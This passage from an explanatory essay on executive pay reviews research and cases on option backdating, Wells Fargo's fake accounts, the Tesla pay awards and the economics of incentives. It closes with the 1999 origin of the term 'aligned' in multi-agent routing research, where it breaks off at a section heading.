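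Companies that grant a lot of stock may differ in other ways that make false accounts more likely, such as growing fast. In 2010, Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker compared chief executives who worked in similar circumstances but had different amounts of stock and options. They found no sign that those with more were more likely to have irregular accounts, and some evidence that they were less likely to. Results also vary with how researchers measure incentives and manipulation. Executives sell more stock when profits look inflated, which is some evidence that they gain from the inflation, but it remains uncertain whether stock pay causes much of the manipulation.

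### The accounts nobody asked for

The US bank Wells Fargo wanted each customer to use many of its products, such as a current account, a savings account and a credit card. It set sales goals for its branches and paid bonuses to staff who met them. A new account counted towards a goal even if the customer didn't know about it.

In September 2016, two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties totalling $185 million on Wells Fargo. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order, the bank's own analysis had found that employees might have opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted 565,443 credit card applications without customers' permission. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred fees totalling roughly $2 million. The bank had by then dismissed about 5,300 people for this. The next year, after reviewing a longer period, it raised its estimate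 to as many as 3.5 million accounts. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US government.

The fees were tiny for a bank of that size, so the fake accounts were worth almost nothing to it even before the penalties. Opening them was nearly a pure case of Baker's second action, which raises the measure without adding value.

Bonuses were only part of the reason. An investigation for Wells Fargo's independent directors reported in 2017 that employees who broke the rules more often blamed pressure from their managers than the bonuses. Jensen had warned in 2003 that senior managers who insist on meeting a target no matter what encourage lying, just as bonuses do. He and his colleagues also recommended that every bonus plan let the company take money back if the results later proved false. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of its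 former chief executive's pay, but only after the scandal became public.

### Why it worked for windshields

In some jobs, paying for results works very well. The best-known example is Safelite, an American company that replaces broken car windshields. In the mid-1990s it switched from paying its installers by the hour to paying them per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum. In a 2000 study of the change, the economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people doing more work. Most of the rest came from a change in who worked there, since fast workers could now earn more at Safelite than elsewhere. Pay rose by about 10%, and profits rose too.

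Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the installers would have rushed the work if quality were hard to observe, but a badly fitted windshield soon leaks or cracks, and the customer complains. Safelite's computer system recorded who had done each job, and that installer had to redo a bad one in his own time and pay for the new glass. Installers also couldn't easily invent work, because the count depended on customers arriving with broken windshields. In Baker's terms, *g* was therefore close to *f*.

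An executive's work is hard to check. A manager who cuts maintenance or research can raise profit for several years before the damage shows, and by then she may have collected her bonuses and moved to another company.

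## How did option backdating work, and how was it found?

Backdating means recording a stock option grant as made on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. Most companies granted options at the money, with the exercise price equal to the share price on the grant date, so an earlier date could give the executive a lower exercise price. That is worth as much to the executive as an equal rise in the share price. Inflating profit to raise the share price takes effort and may not work, whereas a company could lower the exercise price by writing a different date on a form.

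Suppose a board decides on 30 June to grant its chief executive 100,000 options. The share price is $30, but it was $20 on 1 June, so the company dates the grant 1 June. She now has the right to buy $30 shares for $20. Her options are "in the money", meaning the exercise price is below the share price. They start with a gain of $10 each, or $1 million in total. Forelle and Bandler (2006), in *The Perfect Payday*, used the same prices to explain backdating to readers of the *Wall Street Journal*.

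| Share price when she exercises | Her gain if the exercise price is $30 | Her gain if the exercise price is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0 | $0 |
| $25 | $0 | $0.5 million |
| $30 | $0 | $1 million |
| $50 | $2 million | $3 million |

Companies justified options by arguing that executives would gain only if shareholders did. With the backdated grant, she makes $1 million even if the share price never moves, so her first $1 million doesn't reward anything she does after the grant. She makes $500,000 if shareholders lose a sixth of their money. She still has a reason to raise the price, since each dollar above $30 is worth $100,000 to her under either grant. She also loses money if the price falls from $30 toward $20, which she wouldn't with ordinary options. Backdating therefore harmed her incentives less than it harmed the accuracy of what the company told shareholders about them.

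The false date also hides an expense. Under the accounting rule of the time, the expense for an option was the amount by which the share price exceeded the exercise price on the day the option's terms became final. The company should therefore record $1 million, spread over the years she has to work to earn the options. It records nothing, so its reported profit is too high.

The company may also underpay its tax. At-the-money options were exempt from the $1 million limit on deducting an executive's pay because they counted as performance-based. Suppose her salary already uses up the limit, and she exercises her options when the share price is $50. The company deducts her whole $3 million gain, although at least the first $1 million had nothing to do with performance. At a tax rate of 35%, it underpays by at least $350,000.

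### When is it legal?

A board can lawfully grant options in the money. *Corporate Law Alert*, a note to clients from the law firm Stoel Rives, advises that most ways of granting options are legal if nobody forges documents and the company properly approves, discloses, accounts for and pays tax on the grants. The grants must also comply with the company's option plan, whose rules shareholders have usually approved.

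In the example, the board could have dated the grant 30 June and priced the options at $20 when the share price was $30. This would have been legal if the plan allowed it and the company disclosed the discount and recorded the $1 million expense. Backdating becomes fraud when the company knowingly uses the false date to mislead shareholders about what it has paid.

A grant completed on paper after its stated date wasn't necessarily backdated, since the board could have settled it on 1 June and had someone type it up on 30 June. Under the *Letter from Chief Accountant to Lawrence Salva, Chairman, Committee on Corporate Reporting* (2006), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, companies could use the earlier date if the recipient, the number of options and the price were all final by then. But some companies had cancelled awards or lowered exercise prices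 when the share price fell before the paperwork was complete. The SEC's accountants thought these companies should use the later date for all their awards, including those they hadn't changed, because the awards had not really been final.

### A pattern in share prices

Economists came across backdating while looking for something else. In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1996) studied 620 option grants to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after a grant, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. Yermack concluded that chief executives were receiving options shortly before good news, a practice later called spring-loading.

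In 2000, David Aboody and Ron Kasznik found a similar rise after grants that companies seemed to make on a fixed schedule. Since nobody could choose the date of such a grant, they suggested that executives were timing the news instead. Both explanations assume that executives knew something about their company that investors didn't.

Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, examined a larger and later sample in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (2004). It covered 5,977 grants made between 1992 and 2002, and he separated out the scheduled ones, which fell at about the same time each year. Among the 1,668 grants that were clearly unscheduled, share prices fell by an average of 3% in the 30 trading days before the grant, after adjusting for market movements. They then rose by 2% in the next ten days and almost another 2% in the twenty after that. The pattern was much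 weaker for scheduled grants, and it grew stronger over the years.

Executives would have had to be remarkably good at predicting when a falling share price would reach its lowest point to produce this pattern by foresight. It is easy to produce with hindsight, because if someone picks the day with the lowest price in a past month, the price will usually have fallen before that day and risen after it.

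Lie looked for evidence of whether grant dates were chosen with foresight or in hindsight. A chief executive may know that her company will soon announce good results, but she is unlikely to know what the whole stock market will do next week. Lie therefore split each company's returns into the part predicted by market-wide movements and the part specific to the company. He compared each grant date with five random dates for the same company, one to six months away.

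The market-driven part of stock returns tended to be low in the two days before unscheduled grants and high in the two days after. Inside knowledge alone should not have produced this pattern. Lie could no longer detect the market-driven pattern when he looked only at grants made within a day of the previous year's date, which left almost no room to choose. He concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates afterwards, unless executives had an extraordinary ability to forecast the market.

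Lie could not rule that out entirely. Earlier research had found that insiders' share purchases predict the market over long periods, though Lie knew of no evidence that insiders could predict it over days or weeks. The method also couldn't identify which companies had backdated, or how much of the pattern backdating explained.

### The two-day rule

A change in the law provided a better test. Before 29 August 2002, a company could often wait until after the end of its financial year to report a grant, so a grant in January might stay private for more than a year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, cut the limit to two business days. The new rule would not have hurt an executive who could foresee good news, but a company that reported on time could no longer backdate a grant by more than two business days to get a lower price.

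Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, studied 3,735 unscheduled grants made to chief executives between the rule change and November 2004. They compared the larger companies in this group with a similar set from the 32 months before the change. They also sorted all the later grants by how long the company took to report them. The table shows average returns, adjusted for market movements.

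| Grants | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, before the rule | −5.6% | +3.7% |
| Larger companies, after the rule | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| All companies after the rule, reported within one day | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Reported after two days | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Reported after three days | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| Reported later still | −3.1% | +7.3% |

Most of the pattern disappeared when the rule took effect. The remaining pattern was too small to distinguish from chance for grants reported within a day. For grants reported after two or three days, it was concentrated in the days right around the grant, when a company could still have picked a better date.

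Executives may also have become more careful after the Enron scandal, which could explain part of the difference between the first two rows. But that doesn't explain why the pattern grew with the reporting delay when every company faced the same rule. Late reporters tended to be smaller companies, whose share prices often move more, and this may have increased the last figure. But larger price swings alone wouldn't put the low point on the grant date. Heron and Lie's conclusion that backdating caused most of the earlier pattern is therefore well supported.

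### How many companies did it?

The average returns don't show how common backdating was, since a few extreme cases could produce the same averages as many mild ones. *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009) estimated how common it was from 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005.

For each grant, they checked whether the share price did better in the 20 trading days after it than in the 20 days before. Without manipulation, it should do worse about half the time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of grants are manipulated, and that the price does better after every one of them. The other grants split evenly, so the fraction *q* of all grants after which the price does worse is

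*q* = ½(1 − *p*), which means that *p* = 1 − 2*q*.

The price did worse after 43.2% of the grants, so *p* is 1 − 2 × 0.432, or 13.6%. Among unscheduled grants at the money, where companies had both a reason and an opportunity to backdate, the estimate was 23.0% before the two-day rule and 10.0% after it. After the rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late. Before the rule, it was higher at technology companies (32.0%) than at others (20.1%), and higher where share prices moved a lot, because choosing the date is worth most there.

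Heron and Lie applied the same method to each company's average and estimated that 29.2% of the companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

The estimate covers any kind of manipulation, and it would also count a company that preferred to grant options after its shares had fallen. But the same formula gives only 0.3% for grants reported within a day, which a company could hardly have backdated, so other practices seem to add little. The method can also miss real cases. If a price has risen steadily for two months, a company that can backdate by up to a month will choose the earliest day it can, and the price may have risen more before that day than after it.

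### The newspaper's odds

In March 2006 Forelle and Bandler examined named executives rather than averages, and reported the odds that each one's grants would have fallen on such favourable dates by chance. Jeffrey Rich, chief executive of Affiliated Computer Services, had received six grants between 1995 and 2002, all dated just before a rise in the share price. The *Journal* put the odds at about one in 300 billion. Rich called the timing "blind luck" and denied any backdating.

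Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues object that such calculations assume the company chose the grant date at random. A board may prefer to grant options after a fall, when it thinks the shares are cheap. Affiliated Computer Services told the *Journal* that it granted options when there was "a natural dip in the stock price". So even if a date was very unlikely to come up at random, the company may have chosen it honestly, and Forelle and Bandler acknowledged that the odds didn't prove wrongdoing. But a preference for dips doesn't explain why the price so reliably rose soon afterwards.

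Documents could provide stronger evidence of backdating. Brooks Automation, which made equipment for chip factories, reported an option grant to its chief executive dated 31 May 2000. Its shares fell by more than 20% that day and rose by more than 30% the next. A report he signed a week later listed other option dealings on 31 May but not the grant, which the company first reported in August.

### Investigations and three cases

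In 2003 the SEC alleged that an administrator at Peregrine Systems, a software company, had backdated options by looking back over the period between quarterly board meetings and choosing the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. As a result, Peregrine had understated its expenses by about $90 million. SEC chairman Christopher Cox testified in September 2006 that the agency was investigating more than 100 companies, at a hearing the Senate Banking Committee published as *Stock Options Backdating* (2009).

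Columbia Journalism Review's *Dang, That's Good* credits the *Journal*'s reporting with prompting investigations of 140 companies, the departure of 80 executives and criminal charges against ten people. Those 140 companies would be only about 6% of the number Heron and Lie estimated.

William McGuire, who ran UnitedHealth, a large health insurer, had a contract that let him choose the dates of his own option grants by telling the head of the board's pay committee. One grant, equal to 14.6 million options after later share splits, was dated to the day of the company's lowest share price in 1999. A director told the *Journal* that the board had made this grant when McGuire signed his contract and had not backdated it. McGuire left after an outside law firm reported to the board that UnitedHealth had probably backdated many of its grants.

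In December 2007 the SEC alleged that UnitedHealth had concealed more than $1 billion in option pay over about a decade. McGuire settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC valued the settlement at $468 million, most of it bonuses, option profits and unexercised options that he returned to the company. The settlement also included a $7 million penalty and a ten-year ban on running a public company.

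The board of Brocade, a maker of data-storage equipment, let its chief executive, Gregory Reyes, grant options to employees as a committee of one. The SEC alleged that he and the head of human resources had backdated documents, inflating the company's net income by as much as $1 billion in one year. A jury convicted Reyes in 2007. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2009 because a prosecutor had told the jury that Brocade's finance department didn't know about the backdating, despite evidence that some of its staff did. A second jury convicted him in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and a $15 million fine.

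When the *Journal* asked Comverse, a telecoms company, about its option grants, the company replied that they had all followed the law. A week later it announced a review, and it soon admitted it expected to correct its accounts. Prosecutors and the SEC accused its chief executive, Kobi Alexander, and two colleagues of backdating grants for years. The SEC also alleged that Alexander and the finance chief had granted options to employees who didn't exist, creating a secret reserve to hand out later. Alexander went to Namibia in 2006 and fought extradition for a decade. In 2010 he agreed to pay about $54 million to settle with the SEC. He returned in 2016 to plead guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

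### Was it just ordinary pay?

One defence of backdating is that it was ordinary pay in disguise. If a board thinks its chief executive is worth another $1 million, it can give her a bonus, more options or a lower exercise price, and the cost to shareholders is much the same. Many backdated options also went to ordinary employees whom technology companies were competing to hire. The extra gain could be small compared with the rest of an option's value. Forelle and Bandler calculated that Rich would have made only about 15% less if the exercise price of each of his grants had been the average share price for that year.

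The usual argument is that backdating was wrong because it was disguised. Fortune's *On the theory that backdating's not illegal if you account for it* (2007) answers readers who had pointed out that backdating could be legal. Shareholder-approved option plans almost always required the exercise price to be the market price on the day of the grant. A company whose plan did not require this would still have had to describe the practice in several public documents. The article includes a mock disclosure in which a company explains that it sometimes pretends to have granted options weeks earlier, purely for its own amusement.

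Lie had asked a pay consultant why boards didn't simply grant more options or set a lower price openly. The consultant replied that plans limited the number of options, that a discount would reduce reported profit, and that shareholders disliked both discounts and large grants. These constraints gave shareholders some control over pay, and a false date let companies avoid them. The defence may be right that some boards would have paid the same amount openly. But a board with nothing to hide had no need to falsify the date, and doing so denied shareholders the chance to object.

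### After the scandal

*Testimony of Erik Lie* (2006) urged the Senate to require same-day reporting of option grants. Cox told the same hearing that he didn't know whether this was feasible, because companies operating across time zones already struggled to meet the two-day deadline. By then, companies had to expense even at-the-money options, which removed one reason to disguise a discount.

Many companies also began granting options on fixed dates each year. This prevents backdating, but the chief executive then knows the grant date in advance and has a reason to want a lower share price just before it, even though the options are meant to make her want a higher one. Schonlau and coauthors found that share prices tended to fall before these scheduled grants and rise after them, especially where the chief executive had more to gain and more power to influence the price. Some of these executives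 appeared to be changing what their companies announced, and when, to push the price down before the grant.

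## Did stock pay make executives serve shareholders?

Stock pay grew enormously after 1980, and American shareholders did well over the same period, but that doesn't show that the pay caused the gains. Economists also disagree about why boards offered so much of it. Some think boards bargain for sensible pay given what good executives could earn elsewhere (the optimal contracting view), while others think executives influence the people who set their pay (the managerial power view). Other critics accept that pay followed the share price but argue that it should have been tied to something else.

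### Bigger companies, bigger pay

The best-known evidence for optimal contracting is Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier's 2008 paper *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* In their model, companies compete for a limited supply of talented chief executives, and a more talented one raises any company's value by a slightly larger percentage. If one candidate would add 0.02% more than another, hiring her is worth $200,000 to a $1 billion company and $20 million to a $100 billion company. The largest companies therefore outbid the rest for the best executives.

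With the values Gabaix and Landier used, pay is proportional to

*S*^(1/3) × *M*^(2/3),

where *S* is the size of the executive's own company and *M* is the size of a typical large company. If only her company doubles in size, her pay rises by 26%. If every company doubles, her pay doubles too, because all her potential employers would now bid more. The market value of large US companies rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did chief executives' pay, as the formula predicts.

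Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the most talented earns about six times as much.

The model fits earlier decades badly. Frydman and Saks found that large companies grew a great deal between the late 1940s and the 1970s while executives' median pay hardly changed. Companies may rarely have competed for each other's executives then, but something besides company size would have to explain why they started. The model also covers only how much executives earn, so it could be right even if stock pay had never changed anyone's behaviour.

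### Who bargains for the shareholders?

In their 2004 book *Pay without Performance*, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that managerial power shapes executive pay. They argue that directors are agents too, and spend the shareholders' money. A director who fights the chief executive over pay risks an unpleasant working relationship and perhaps his seat, and gains almost nothing if he wins. Bebchuk and Fried think the main limit on pay is the outrage it may cause among investors and the press. Executives therefore prefer pay that outsiders find hard to see or value, such as generous pensions.

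If this is right, stock pay can't fully solve agency problems, because the pay itself may be an agency problem. Ma and Shleifer list excessive pay among the ways managers take a company's wealth outright.

Jensen and Murphy had campaigned for stock pay, but by 2005 their description of how boards set pay had much in common with Bebchuk and Fried's. Jensen and colleagues explain that pay proposals usually start in the company's own human resources department, and that top managers approve them before the board's pay committee sees them. When a board hires a chief executive from outside, it typically picks the person before discussing pay, which leaves it poorly placed to bargain.

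The candidate may also have a professional negotiate for them. Joseph Bachelder, the best-known negotiator for American executives, charged nearly $1,000 an hour and routinely got the hiring company to pay his fees. He once told a client that he had known from the first day they would get everything they wanted, because the company had put its general counsel, who would soon report to the client, in charge of the talks.

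Jensen and colleagues nevertheless think that most pay committee members are honest and well-meaning. They blame a process that leaves directors short of time, information and negotiating skill. This helps explain why boards pay especially generously when they hire outsiders. The managerial power view does not easily explain that generosity, because outsiders have had no chance to befriend the directors. It also does not easily explain why pay rose fastest in the 1990s, when boards were generally becoming more independent of management.

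### Pay for luck

In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested the two views against each other in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* If boards bargain well, they should follow Holmstrom's reasoning and keep observable luck out of pay, whereas a chief executive who sets her own pay would reward herself for good luck.

Bertrand and Mullainathan studied 51 large American oil companies, using data from 1977 to 1994. The price of oil greatly affects these companies, and no single executive controls it. The researchers estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price could explain, then compared how executive pay responded to that part with how it responded to performance in general.

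When shareholders' wealth rose by 1%, the chief executive's pay rose by about 0.38%, or by about 0.35% when the oil price caused the rise. If boards had filtered out luck, the second figure would have been near zero. Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar results in a wider group of companies, measuring luck by movements in exchange rates and whole industries. Pay for luck was 23% to 33% lower when the board had an additional large shareholder.

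Defenders of optimal contracting can reasonably reply that when oil is expensive, every oil company is worth more, so by Gabaix and Landier's logic a good oil executive is worth more to rival companies. A company that ignored the oil price when setting her pay might lose her. Holmstrom's warning about drilling decisions is another reason not to remove the oil price from pay entirely. Neither argument explains why a large shareholder on the board should make a difference, but companies with such shareholders may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure.

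Later researchers asked whether bad luck also lowered executives' pay. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn reported in 2006 that pay fell less after bad luck than it rose after good luck, which looks more like managerial power than insurance or competition. Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen re-examined the question in 2020 and found no reliable difference. In a study of 78 American oil and gas companies over 24 years, published the same year, Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found that a 10% rise in the oil price went with a 2% rise in executives' pay. In their data, however, pay rose more readily than it fell, and the effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board.

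Research has firmly established that executives get paid for luck, and the evidence on boards gives some support to the managerial power view. But an oil executive who receives a windfall can still earn more by running the company well, so pay for luck may waste shareholders' money without making her less willing to work for them.

### What happens when pay changes

Companies tend to be more successful when their executives own more of them. Writing in the online magazine ProMarket, the economist Alex Edmans cites research in which companies whose chief executives owned a substantial stake returned 4% to 10% a year more to shareholders than companies whose chief executives owned little. As with the 1988 study of board members' holdings, success may explain the ownership rather than the reverse. Stronger tests use changes in pay that had little to do with a company's prospects.

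In a 2017 paper, Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend studied companies that plan option grants several years at a time. A chief executive may get the same number of options each year for three years and then a much larger grant when a new cycle begins, on a date the company chose long before. A 10% increase in new options made the share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, largely because the company borrowed more. Jensen and Meckling had suggested options partly to make cautious managers take more risk, and this is good evidence that options have this effect. Whether shareholders gain depends on whether managers were too cautious to begin with.

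An accounting change in the mid-2000s provided another test by requiring US companies to record an expense for options. Hundreds of companies let executives exercise existing options early to keep this expense out of their reported profits. Each company's compliance date depended on when its financial year ended, which is close to random for this purpose. Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found that when chief executives could cash in their options early, they cut investment, reported higher short-term profits, and then sold more shares.

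In 2017, Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal studied the opposite change by comparing companies where shareholders' proposals for longer-term executive pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The companies where the proposals passed went on to have higher market values and operating profits, and invested more in innovation. Few votes were that close, which makes the result less secure, but it fits well with Ladika and Sautner's.

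Together these studies are strong evidence that stock pay affects what executives do. They also suggest that when an executive can sell her stock matters at least as much as how much she gets. The 1990 figure of $3.25 per $1,000 does not reflect timing, because a share she can sell tomorrow counts the same as one she must keep for ten years.

Directors don't seem to regard pay as executives' main motivation. In a survey that Edmans, Tom Gosling and Dirk Jenter published in 2023, directors and investors both rated executives' inner motivation and reputation as stronger motivators than incentive pay. Two-thirds of the directors said they would sacrifice some shareholder value to avoid a controversy over pay. Directors may flatter the executives they chose when rating their motives, but the answer about controversy would be odd from a board that always bargains for shareholders.

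### When the share price is too high

Stock pay is based on the assumption that a higher share price is good for shareholders. Jensen (2004) argued in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* that this assumption fails badly when investors already value a company at far more than it is worth. The company could then earn the profits they expect only by luck, and if the chief executive admits this, the share price will collapse. She may instead buy other companies to give an impression of growth, spend heavily on doubtful projects, and finally falsify the accounts.

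Jensen's main example was the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. At its peak, investors valued Enron at $70 billion. Jensen guessed that it was worth about $30 billion, since it had a good business and had been a major innovator. The other $40 billion was investors' mistake and would have disappeared whatever anyone did. Enron's managers tried to defend the inflated valuation with accounting tricks, hidden debts and overhyped ventures, and destroyed the real $30 billion as well.

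Stock pay makes this temptation worse. Suppose a company's shares trade at $70 but are worth $30, and propping up the price will eventually make them worthless. The table shows what the chief executive gets from a million options with an exercise price of $40, or from a million shares.

| What she holds | She tells investors the truth | She props up the price and sells in time | She props up the price but can't sell until the truth is out |
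|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million options | $0 | $30 million | $0 |
| 1 million shares | $30 million | $70 million | $0 |

With options, the executive loses nothing by deceiving investors and may make $30 million. With shares, she has something to lose, but she still gains $40 million if she sells in time. Only an executive who holds shares and can't sell them early is clearly better off telling the truth.

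Jensen supports the argument with a study of acquisitions by Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz. Between 1998 and 2001, the shareholders of companies announcing acquisitions lost $240 billion in the three days around the announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. In 87 especially bad deals, they lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar the company spent. Overpaying for an acquisition can't lose a company more than the price of the acquisition, so investors must also have been revising their view of the buyer. These buyers had unusually high valuations and paid mostly with their own shares. Jensen accepts that their earlier acquisitions may have been good, in which case the managers had not been fooling investors all along.

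He also cites a study of 100 companies that had to correct their published profits in 2000 and 2001. Their chief executives held options with an average built-in gain of $30.1 million, compared with $2.3 million at similar companies that made no corrections. But the larger gains may have been a result of exaggerated profits rather than a cause, because exaggerating profits probably raises a company's share price, which makes its executives' options more valuable.

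Takeovers can't correct the problem of overpriced shares, because nobody makes money by buying an overpriced company and bringing its price down. Jensen wanted boards to correct it instead, and suggested that they regularly talk to short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall and so have a reason to look for bad news. He also told managers to talk down their own share price if it rose too high.

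### Did Jensen recant?

Jensen died in 2024. Stulz quotes the *New York Times* obituary, according to which Jensen "acknowledged that his ideas had spiraled out of control". The journalist Adrian Wooldridge wrote that Jensen had undergone "the equivalent of a religious conversion" in the late 1990s. Nicholas Lemann's 2019 book *Transaction Man* had already done much to spread the view that Jensen recanted. People who hold this view also point to his late research on integrity and to "enlightened value maximization", a phrase from his 2001 work on companies' duties to employees, customers and communities.

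Stulz, one of the economists behind the acquisitions study, thinks they have misread Jensen, whose 2001 paper still says that managers should maximize the long-run value of the company. The paper adds that managers can't do this if they mistreat an important group such as employees or customers, which Stulz thinks is just as true without the word "enlightened". Jensen objected to asking managers to serve every group at once, because they would have no way to choose between conflicting interests and nobody could judge how well they had done. By integrity he meant that an organization works as a whole, which a car with a flat tire does not.

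The 2005 paper on pay supports Stulz. By then, some critics had gone further than Jensen. Roger Martin argued in the *Harvard Business Review* for taking away executives' company stock, and Bruno Frey and Margit Osterloh wrote a paper called *Yes, Managers Should Be Paid Like Bureaucrats*. Jensen and colleagues rejected both proposals. They wanted executives to keep their stock longer and boards to watch them more closely.

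They also wanted options whose exercise price rises each year by the return investors could expect from similarly risky investments. Suppose that return is 10% and the share price starts at $50. After five years the exercise price would be about $80.50. If the share price had grown by only 5% a year, to about $63.80, shareholders would have done better elsewhere. An ordinary option would still pay almost $14, while the new kind would pay nothing.

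Stulz is right that Jensen never gave up the goal of maximizing value or the idea of paying managers for it. But Jensen did change his mind about using the stock price to measure value. In 1990, he and Murphy measured shareholders' wealth by the market's valuation. By 2005, he was writing that "maximizing firm value does not mean maximizing the price of the stock". Stulz notes that a younger Jensen might have suspected that managers who claimed to know better than the market were just protecting their jobs.

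### The man who already owned a fifth of Tesla

In 2018 the carmaker Tesla gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, the largest pay award a listed company had ever offered. It consisted of 12 blocks of options, each for 1% of the company's shares. He would earn a block each time Tesla's market value rose by $50 billion, provided the company also met a target for revenue or profit. If the value rose from about $50 billion to $650 billion, the whole award would be worth up to $55.8 billion.

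Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued on the company's behalf. Musk already held 21.9% of Tesla, and in *Tornetta v. Musk* the judge, McCormick (2024), asked why he needed more shares to have the same interests as other shareholders. His existing stake would gain over $10 billion every time the company's value rose by $50 billion. By Jensen and Murphy's measure, his wealth changed by $219 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, 67 times the figure they had thought too low.

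McCormick drew on a brief by the law professor Charles Elson, who explained that stock pay was a remedy for professional managers having little of their own money at stake. Founders with large stakes, such as Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, had not received such awards.

Tesla's directors replied that shareholders were giving up only about 6% of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. Agency theory gives their argument some support, because in the linear contract an executive's effort rises in proportion to her share. Ignoring dilution from the new shares, Musk's existing stake would have earned him about $131 billion from that growth, and the award raised this by about 42%. Musk also ran the rocket company SpaceX, so Tesla was competing for his time, and owning a lot of Tesla stock doesn't make someone work there rather than elsewhere.

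But the award didn't require Musk to spend any particular amount of time at Tesla, and the board never proposed that it should. He had said he intended to stay whatever happened. McCormick concluded that the directors had never asked whether a smaller award, or none, would have achieved the same thing. Nobody had established that the award caused Tesla's growth, so the growth didn't show that the full award was needed.

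McCormick also found that hardly anyone had bargained for the shareholders, and she cancelled the award. Musk proposed its size, and the board considered no other amount until he changed it himself six months later. The head of the pay committee, who had known him for 15 years, testified that "we were not on different sides of things". The company's general counsel, a main go-between in the talks, was Musk's former divorce lawyer. Such weak bargaining is much what Bebchuk and Fried would predict, although few chief executives have as much influence over a board as Musk.

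But shareholders had backed the award in 2018. Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm* reports that 73% of the votes not belonging to Musk or his brother favoured it, and that Tesla later met every target. McCormick gave that vote little weight because the company had described directors with close ties to Musk as independent. Tesla then sent shareholders her opinion and held another vote. According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, a majority of the disinterested shares backed the award again in June 2024, but she ruled that the vote had come too late to change the result.

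The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award on 19 December 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the court held that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy but did not decide whether the award had been fair. Tornetta won $1 in damages. One of the court's reasons for restoring the award, according to Simpson Thacher (2025), was that Musk's existing shares could not count as payment for six years of work.

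That doesn't contradict McCormick's point about incentives. A large stake can give someone plenty of reason to work hard without being payment for the work. The owner of the furniture shop would still have to pay a salesperson who owned part of it. The appeal settled what Tesla owed Musk for work he had already done, but not whether he had needed the award to do it.

By then Tesla had offered Musk much more. In November 2025, shareholders approved an award worth up to $1 trillion, according to NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package* (2025), whose headline uses New Zealand dollars. He can earn about 12% of the company in new shares if its value reaches $8.5 trillion and it meets targets for profit and for products such as robots and driverless taxis. Musk had said he wanted about 25% of the votes before building up Tesla's work on AI and robotics. That much control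 would make him harder to remove, which the early studies of ownership treated as a possible harm to other shareholders.

EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reports that the new award was worth $132.3 billion when Tesla granted it. The rest of the $158.36 billion was an interim award, which Tesla had granted while the 2018 options were in doubt and which later became void. None of the 2025 stock had vested by the end of that year. A similar lawsuit would be harder to bring now, because Tesla has reincorporated in Texas and requires anyone suing on its behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares.

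The terms also include a way around some of the targets. *Musk’s trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a takeover of Tesla could trigger a huge payout without the company meeting its operational goals, even if the buyer were an affiliated company. In October 2026 the boards of Tesla and SpaceX set up special committees to explore a merger, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026). If SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk's payout could depend on a price agreed between two companies that he runs.

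## How did "aligned" come to be said of AI systems?

A company can change what its chief executive earns but not what she wants, whereas a programmer can choose the score that a learning program tries to raise. In 1999, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California wanted to know which scores to choose when many such programs run at once, and they called the scores they were looking for "aligned".

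Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, applied the idea to routers, the machines that pass packets of data across a network. A router usually sends its packets along their quickest path. If every router does this, all the packets may arrive later than they could have, because each router's choice doesn't account for the delays it causes for the others.

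The same thing can happen on roads. In one of Tumer and Wolpert's examples, six travellers split evenly between two highways, and the trip takes each of them 83 units. Someone then builds a fast link between the highways. Each traveller switches to the best route until nobody can gain by switching again, and the trip then takes each of them 92 units. This is Braess' paradox, in which an extra road makes every journey worse.

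A network's owner could add tolls to discourage routers from using busy links. Tumer and Wolpert treat tolls as a special case of a broader solution, which is to give each router a new goal that need not involve the speed of its own packets. In their terms, a program's private utility is the score it tries to raise, and the world utility is the score the designer wants the whole system to raise. The aim is to "choose private utilities that are aligned with the world utility".

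### Ten drivers and two roads

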